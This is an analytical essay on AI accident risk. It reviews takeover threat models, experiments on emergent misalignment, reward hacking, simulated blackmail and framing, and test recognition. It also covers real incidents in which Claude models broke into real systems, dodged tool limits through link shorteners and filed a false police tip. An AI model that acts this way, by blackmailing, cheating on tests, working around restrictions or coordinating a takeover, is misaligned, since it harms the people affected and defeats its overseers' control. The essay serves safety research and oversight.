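Avoiding the unilateral type would require the rest of the world to remain strong enough to stop any single AI agent. In the model, this lowers s_k for every cause that works through one agent, including hidden aims and causes nobody has thought of. Keeping that strength is like replacing a dangerous material at a chemical plant. Carlsmith thinks this would be difficult if one agent could improve or copy itself very quickly.

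The coordination type is harder to avoid because people would probably guard against the unilateral type by relying on a group of powerful agents to restrain each other. Defending against a superintelligent hacker, for example, may require a superintelligent defender. The group might then be able to take over if its members cooperated. Carlsmith suggests denying them private channels of communication, and relying where possible on humans and on tools that aren't agents. If development continues unabated, however, he thinks some group of agents will probably be able to take over by cooperating eventually.

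Cutting off communication between agents would not prevent correlated attempts. A war or a natural disaster could give many agents an opening at once, and one agent's visible rebellion could encourage others to join. If the attempts were six months apart instead of a few days, people would have a better chance of dealing with the first before the second began. Carlsmith therefore considers the long-term type easier to avoid.

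An unavoidable critical try isn't necessarily likely to fail. Its chances depend on how hard it is to give AI systems safe motives, and on whether people can learn enough about those motives when less is at stake. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) starts with getting an AI system to follow instructions on safe inputs. The system's good behaviour then has to carry over to "dangerous inputs", situations in which it really could go rogue and succeed.

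### Two authors of the 2016 paper, ten years on

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke publicly about these risks in November 2026. Amodei now runs Anthropic. Christiano, who helped invent training AI models on human ratings, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei links his present views to that early work. He thinks the size of the risks depends on how people build and govern AI. Nobody can reduce them to zero, he says, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small". In his view, whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

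Amodei opposes a pause but now thinks that development is moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei thereby accepts the objection about time. In the November essay, he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and slow frontier development more generally. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

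Amodei's critics think he underestimates the difficulty. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland believes such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

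Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic. In an August 2026 debate with the researcher Geoffrey Irving, he said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", but Irving strongly disagreed.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

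Christiano is more specific about present safety work. In an interview that month, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised his view that fixing reward hacking and building better ways to grade models will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Christiano therefore seems to accept the method claim for the next few generations but doubt that it extends to superintelligence. For example, Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and Hinton regard training on human ratings, Christiano's own best-known contribution, as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people.

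Christiano also treats recent failures as precursors. He told the Toronto audience that the last three to six months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". But he doesn't think developers can rely on tests for clear evidence. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

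He also described how AI might go from having moderate effects to being "superhuman" in a few months, too quickly for companies and governments to respond unless they had already prepared. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said. He therefore wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models now, and to resume only when they have a reliable way to slow down later.

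## Experiments on whether fixing small AI failures carries over

The argument about critical tries is largely about how far lessons from one AI system apply to another, and researchers can test part of this directly. They can copy a model, train a small fault into some of the copies, and then compare how all the copies behave when tested for more serious misbehavior. Nobody would run the equivalent experiment on refineries, which would mean causing small leaks at some of them to see whether more of those exploded. The serious failures in the AI experiments, such as blackmail, are simulated. Small and serious failures often turn out to share a cause, but many fixes work only in situations close to the ones the researchers used.

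### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The set had 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users in the examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and told users to electrocute themselves. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

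*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison groups from the insecure-code experiment. One group of models learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues thought the difference was that only the original examples implied an assistant with bad intentions.

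Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested each copy on 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Copies trained on bad advice became broadly misaligned, but copies trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

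Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was most active on lines spoken by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies reduced their misbehaviour.

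Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A nasty character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including the rest of its conduct. The insecure code and the suggestion to rob a bank would then have the same cause. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download. When they added this pattern to another model that shared only the first stage of training, 2.83 percent of that model's answers became misaligned.

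The strength of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight downloadable models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For 12 of the sets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and the control models' behaviour barely changed. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average shift ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B.

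Both extreme results are hard to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left parts of it untouched, so its result may reflect the method's limited effect more than any resistance to misalignment. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which is more sceptical, also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found that the results depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the data.

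### Learning to cheat on coding tests

Researchers wrote the insecure code and bad advice to be harmful. Reward hacking is closer to a real accident because it arises on its own while developers are trying to train a model to do something useful. Amodei and colleagues also illustrated this small failure with the cleaning robot in 2016.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high scores. The tasks were similar to those Anthropic uses in its real training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also became more willing to cooperate with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. In experiments of this kind, models have also tried to evade human oversight.

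Jose and Stastny built a simpler version with Llama-3.3-70B, a downloadable model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that correct solutions would fail. The model could still pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions hinted at how. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

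The researchers then measured more serious misbehaviour. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that it will get a larger role if one more human manager breaks the rules. It can invent a violation and frame someone. Misbehaviour across all the tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models trained on a version with the loopholes closed also misbehaved less.

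Closing the loopholes for only some models removed a cause of small failures in those models and left it in the others. Testing the prevention claim requires this kind of experiment, which nobody can run on refineries. The claim held here, at least for simulated harm. The small and serious failures were also more closely linked than in most industrial examples, because learning the small failure seems to have helped produce the more serious ones.

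Another remedy, inoculation prompting, broke this link without stopping the cheating. It adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as telling the model that its only goal is to pass the tests. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still learned to cheat, but scored about the same on graver misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. This result counts against the prediction claim, because the number of times a model cheated would not have distinguished the inoculated models from the dangerous ones.

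Other groups got different results. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test but became more deceptive on others. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The common cause seems real, but how much misbehaviour it produces and which remedy stops it depend on the model and the training.

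### Fixes that pass the usual tests

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to repair. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code on just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Using 120 correct answers about health instead, which were unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 percent.

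*An Emergent Mirage* casts some doubt on such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but the speed was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers removed that difference, they could make the models misaligned, repair them and make them misaligned again.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they tested several fixes with the usual questions and then with similar questions containing a cue from the harmful training data. For example, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were harmless. The model gave normal answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

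| Model and attempted fix | Cue added to the question | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with 80% harmless recipes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with 10% good conversations | Answer in the form of code | under 0.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code | Answer in the form of code | near 0% | 0.41% |
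| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | The question is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

The GPT-4.1 result partly revises the original study. Training on insecure code with an innocent explanation had seemed harmless only because nobody had tested GPT-4.1 with questions that resembled the training examples.

Repeating the standard questions more times would not have revealed the problem. Suppose a tester asks all eight questions 100 times each and gets no misaligned answers. By the 3/n rule, the true rate on those questions is probably below 0.4 percent, but the tester still doesn't know how the model responds to prompts about fishing trips.

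Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 percent of its answers to questions that used that format. Inoculating it with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying almost always stopped this. But when the researchers repeated that instruction during testing, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. Even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character sometimes caused this.

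The fixes still often eliminated misbehaviour on ordinary questions and reduced it on questions with cues. Inoculation also worked better when the model learned from its own answers, which is closer to how companies use it. In an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, learning from its own answers cut misaligned answers to the original cue from 21.6 to 11.6 percent and eliminated them for similar cues.

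Two methods found problems that the usual questions missed. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in models trained on only 5 percent insecure code by asking for answers in the form of code. Wang and colleagues looked inside the model and found that their "toxic persona" pattern became more active when 5 percent of the training data was malicious. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. This gives some support to Karnofsky's hope that looking inside a system can reveal problems that don't show in its behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues had found the pattern by studying models that were already misbehaving openly, so it might miss an unfamiliar kind of misalignment.

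Domingues and colleagues tested how well a short set of questions predicts wider misbehaviour. They asked all 104 of their trained models the eight questions from the original study, and compared the answers with the results on about 3,200 other test items. The two agreed well on how misaligned each model was overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A low score was less informative. Training on bad mathematics produced an average of zero misaligned answers to the eight questions, but deception rose by 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1. (If a model was already deceptive in 60 percent of cases, a shift of that size would bring it to about 72 percent.)

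In these models, a high rate of bad answers to a few questions was a good sign of wider problems, but a rate of zero was weak evidence that there were none. Elliott and colleagues found a weaker hint of the same pattern at chemical plants.

### Teaching Claude Why

Companies also have to fix misbehaviour they did not create on purpose. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. In a typical case, a model reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this in its Claude models.

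Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful action in 22 percent of trials on average. They then generated many similar dilemmas and trained it on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

Next, they prompted the model to reason about its values while it resisted temptation, and removed the prompt before training on the responses. This worked much better. They also tried examples in which a human user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

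| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

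The last two methods did equally well on this test, but the model trained to give advice did best on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without reducing misalignment much.

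The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. The researchers concluded that a model needs to learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as see examples of it.

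Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped. In one experiment they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

These results are good evidence for a limited version of the prevention claim. Fixes aimed at a general cause, here the model's poor understanding of why some actions are wrong, carried over to failures the researchers had not trained on, while fixes aimed at one symptom mostly did not.

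Kutasov and colleagues also point to Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

By December 2026 another team at Anthropic had given a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post on the team's plans, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that trained behaviour often doesn't carry over to situations unlike those in training. Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey has a reason to stress the problem, because the post argues for more work on understanding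 models from the inside, which is what the team does. But Lindsey also sees unpublished results, and the post is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over well but also found that much of the obvious training did not.

### When later training pulls the other way

Several groups have tested teaching a model principles through documents before training it on examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that this can have a large effect. Two models given identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

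In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well the effect holds up. They invented a world in which the model chooses ships for trading runs, and wrote documents describing dispatchers who follow an ethical charter even when it costs them money. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 190 million tokens of this text, and then on 8,192 choices in which following the charter and pursuing profit both meant choosing the same ship.

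When the researchers later made profit and the charter conflict, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the choices, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, however, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so only asking them about their principles would not have revealed the change.

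Baines and colleagues also tested whether the model would follow rules it had read about but had not seen demonstrated in its later training. The charter had seven rules, and the later training demonstrated five of them. The model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not read about the charter. The improvement is real, but 53 percent would not be good enough for a safety rule. The researchers caution that companies may use better methods than the public ones tested in the study.

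Jose and Stastny tested a fix that backfired. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests, hoping to get the benefit of inoculation without changing the later training. The model appeared to accept the idea and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them.

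Anthropic's documents worked much better, perhaps because its later training also rewarded good behaviour. In the other two experiments, some or all of the later training rewarded the opposite of what the researchers wanted. If this explanation is right, teaching principles first helps when the later training is sound but does little to protect against mistakes in it. Kutasov and colleagues seem to agree, since they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

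### From smaller models to larger ones

Developers of a powerful system would like to test repairs on weaker ones first. In 2023, OpenAI researchers ran an early experiment on a related problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and found that GPT-4 did better than the weaker model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. The result offered some hope that people could one day train systems more capable than themselves, but the experiment did not test whether repairs for misbehaviour work on larger models.

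In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this more directly by having AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obedience to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and then improved it. They found fixes for all ten failures without making the models less capable, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

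The best methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a test the agents had not used during development and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which supports the method claim for modest increases in model size. A hundredfold increase would take about three such steps, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the third. The agents were also fixing failures that smaller models already had and that researchers already knew how to measure, so the study could not show whether the methods would work on failures that appear only in larger models.

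Testing on a small model can also lead researchers to reject a method that works on larger ones. Baines and colleagues found that their documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters, at any amount tested, but did change behaviour in models with 12 billion parameters or more. A little conflicting data could still undo the effect at every larger size, including in the biggest model.

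Size does not seem to be the main reason some models are more easily corrupted than others. Domingues and colleagues found almost the same average shift in Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters (0.217 and 0.220). The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shifted slightly less than the 8-billion-parameter one, but Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, shifted more than either. The eight models also came from different companies and were trained differently, so there are too few to isolate the effect of size.

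A repair that works on one model can fail on another from the same company. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an innocent explanation, that the code was for teaching. When they told the models that a question was for a class, 0.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 7.1 percent of GPT-4.1's. If they had tested only GPT-4o, they would have concluded that the innocent explanation worked.

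Kutasov and colleagues report that their methods have been used on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and that they saw improvements. But they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models, and they say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

### Simulated dangers and test recognition

A model might behave differently if it can detect a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified tests of alignment and often their exact purpose. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, had written without prompting that a question looked like a test.

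Some models distinguish tests from real use internally, whether or not they mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six downloadable models using a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from real use, the probe correctly identified which was which more than 70 percent of the time in every model, where guessing would score 50 percent. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that it changes their behaviour. The study also cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests, which would make results from small models harder to apply to large ones.

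A model that recognizes a test could look safer than it is, especially if it behaves well for strategic reasons, but it could also look less safe. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, some of the original 22 percent was role-play, and a model might be less likely to blackmail a real employee than in the test.

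As a precaution, the researchers experimented on models that had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the dilemma. Those models could not have read about it during that stage, although they might still have found the situation contrived. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Lindsey warns that this method is becoming less reliable, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

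None of the tests involved real harm. The trading assistant framed a fictional manager, and other AI models judged much of the behaviour. In the model of accidents used earlier, these experiments measure how often a cause produces bad behaviour (r_k) in systems where the chance of catastrophe (s_k) is close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a tendency to blackmail did not yet pose a catastrophic risk because AI was not capable enough. No experiment has tested whether a fix still works in a system that could cause a catastrophe.

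## What incidents with deployed AI systems show

None of those experiments harmed anyone. Outside the laboratory, a self-driving test car has killed a pedestrian, and AI agents have broken into real organisations' computers and sent the police a false tip about a murder. If people recorded such events as thoroughly as nuclear plant operators record theirs, they might recognise steps towards a worse accident. Public collections of AI incidents are not good enough for this, but developers' own logs come closer because they also contain events that no outsider noticed.

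### The public databases

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection for developers who want to know "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system". At launch it held more than 1,000 reports of intelligent systems causing safety, fairness or other problems. Most reports are press articles, and one incident can have many, so the database held far fewer incidents than reports.

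The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also draws on the news. It labels an event an incident if the event led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could have. The monitor can therefore include near misses as hazards.

One entry from September 2026, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), illustrates the collection's quality. According to its AI-written summary, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026. About a week after the entry, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. The summary was a fair account of the news at the time, but a collection built on news leaves out incidents that have not yet been disclosed.

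Neither collection can show how often AI systems fail, because neither measures how much people use them. Suppose a database adds 200 incidents one year and 300 the next, while AI agents carry out three times as many tasks. The rate per task has halved, even though the number of incidents has grown. Airlines can divide accidents by departures, and nuclear regulators can divide incidents by reactor-years, but there seems to be no comparable public figure for AI use.

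Press coverage also distorts the record. Journalists write about new or shocking failures, so a kind of failure can appear less often in the record just because it has become ordinary. Most near misses never make the news, and those that do count as one event each, however bad they could have been.

The collections also contain little about what happened after each incident. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) describes a classroom exercise in which students looked up about 30 incidents and noted how people had dealt with each one. For nearly half, they answered that it was unclear or undecided, or that nobody had done anything. Causes are hard to establish too. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) proposes labelling each incident with the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. But labellers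 have to infer the cause from the reports and their own expertise, whereas aviation investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder.

These databases are still useful for the purpose their founders intended. A hospital about to buy a diagnostic program can look up how similar programs have failed, even if it doesn't know how often they fail. This is a modest form of the method claim.

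### The 2016 categories in real accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five research problems, mostly with imaginary examples. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of these problems.

Two fatal car crashes have been used to illustrate the problem of safe exploration, which is how to stop a system from doing harm while it learns. In 2016 a Tesla driving on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida because its software did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after failing to recognise her as a pedestrian while she was crossing away from a crosswalk.

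The federal investigators put more weight on the people operating and overseeing the cars than on these technical failures, which were the focus of press reports. Uber's safety operator had been looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior but "rarely did so", and the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In Florida, the driver relied too heavily on Autopilot, and the car's method of checking that he was paying attention did not work well.

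A cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson was the example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when good feedback is scarce or expensive. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

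The third match is looser. Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with a privacy lawsuit over the customer data Netflix used in a contest to improve its recommendations. The lawsuit arose because people at Netflix made a decision that suited the company but put its customers' privacy at risk, not because an AI system did something unexpected.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the reported causes of such failures are hardly ever technical malfunctions, and that researchers should test their categories against real cases. The recommendation is convincing, but the conclusion about causes rests on a handful of cases they picked to match three categories, so it doesn't show what is typical. The technical faults also mattered more than this conclusion suggests. If the Uber car had recognised the woman, the operator's phone use would have made no difference. But their cases do show a limit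 to the method claim, since better reward functions would not have made Uber's managers watch the recordings.

### Claude on real websites

The most detailed record of AI near misses so far comes from Anthropic, and it began with more serious incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July 2026. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, and the models believed this. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

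Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each run. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which happened in January and which nobody noticed until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

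The larger search is fairly reassuring about break-ins of this kind. One weakness is that Claude was checking Claude, and the two may miss the same things.

Anthropic next looked for milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
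- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting at data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of the tool that fetched web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency that charged for searches. Rijo also notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

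The case that attracted most attention doesn't fit the explanation well. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The model wasn't working around a restriction, because nothing had blocked it. It seems to have done roughly what the task called for, on a page where a sensible person would have stopped.

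The tip was marked as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic spotted it about two months later (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*) and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police objected to the delay, which was long enough for an AI developer to release a new model.

The police had the tip in their files for all of those 81 days, but they couldn't have reported it to any database because they had no way of knowing that an AI system had written it. Aviation is different because the crew in a near collision usually know that they have had one. With AI agents, the developer or the company running the agent may be the only party able to recognise the event.

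Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Rijo, the new tools blocked every case in the report. This test was necessary but easy, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. The blackmail experiments showed that a fix can work well on familiar examples and much worse on unfamiliar ones.

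### What the events could have become

Anthropic judged the October cases to have had "minimal real-world impact", and to be much less severe than the break-ins. The first judgement is about what happened. The table considers what might have happened instead:

| Event | What it could have become | How clear the path is |
|---|---|---|
| False murder tip | Wasted police work, or suspicion of an innocent person | Clear, but it doesn't lead to a catastrophe |
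| Commands run on a university server | Lost data or a broken service | Fairly clear; depends on what the server does |
| Data obtained without the token or fee | Exposure of private records | Depends on the data |
| Link shorteners used to get round a tool's limits | An agent evading limits that contain something dangerous | Very unclear |
| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Disruption of an essential service | Fairly clear; depends on the target |

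Ranking the events by harm gives a different order from ranking them by what they might be precursors of. The false tip upset people most, but even a thousand false tips would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. The use of link shorteners hurt nobody, but it is the clearest example of a model working around a limit on its own tools, and developers would rely on similar limits to contain a much more capable system.

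Whether this makes the link shorteners a precursor is a matter of judgement. Analysts had diagrams of the paths from the stuck breaker at Catawba to core damage, but nobody has a comparable diagram leading from a link shortener to a loss of control. A sceptic can reasonably say that the model was finishing a task in the most convenient way. Someone more worried can reply that an agent that works around small restrictions for convenience may also work around large ones. The October report isn't enough to settle this, because it covers only restrictions that were easy to get round.

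Unlike accident investigators, AI developers can rerun a near miss with one thing changed. Anthropic wanted to know whether its models had attacked real systems only because they believed they were in a simulation. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and gave it to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. The false belief therefore did not fully explain the behavior, at least in that transcript.

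Anthropic nevertheless called the misalignment narrow, because the models kept to their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done or worked with other agents. The company thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude isn't told to carry out a cyberattack. These distinctions are sensible, and an agent that hid its actions would be far more alarming. But the October cases suggest that milder versions of the behaviour also occur in more ordinary work.

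The OECD's entry on the earlier break-ins traces them to misconfigured test environments, but a separate British case makes it harder to blame the network settings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off for the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Someone who read only the OECD's entry might conclude that configuring the tests properly was enough to fix the problem.

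The incident rate was about one in five in the British exercise (nine of 43 runs) and about one in 120 million in the transcripts (four incidents in 481 million). Both figures can be right, because every run in the British exercise gave the model an opportunity to attack something real, while most of the 481 million runs did not. A low incident rate for AI agents therefore means little unless we know how many runs offered a chance to do harm.

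### What the law requires companies to report

Unlike the reporting rules for American nuclear plants, laws on AI mostly use harm to define which incidents must be reported. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, because it covers only incidents that result in death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

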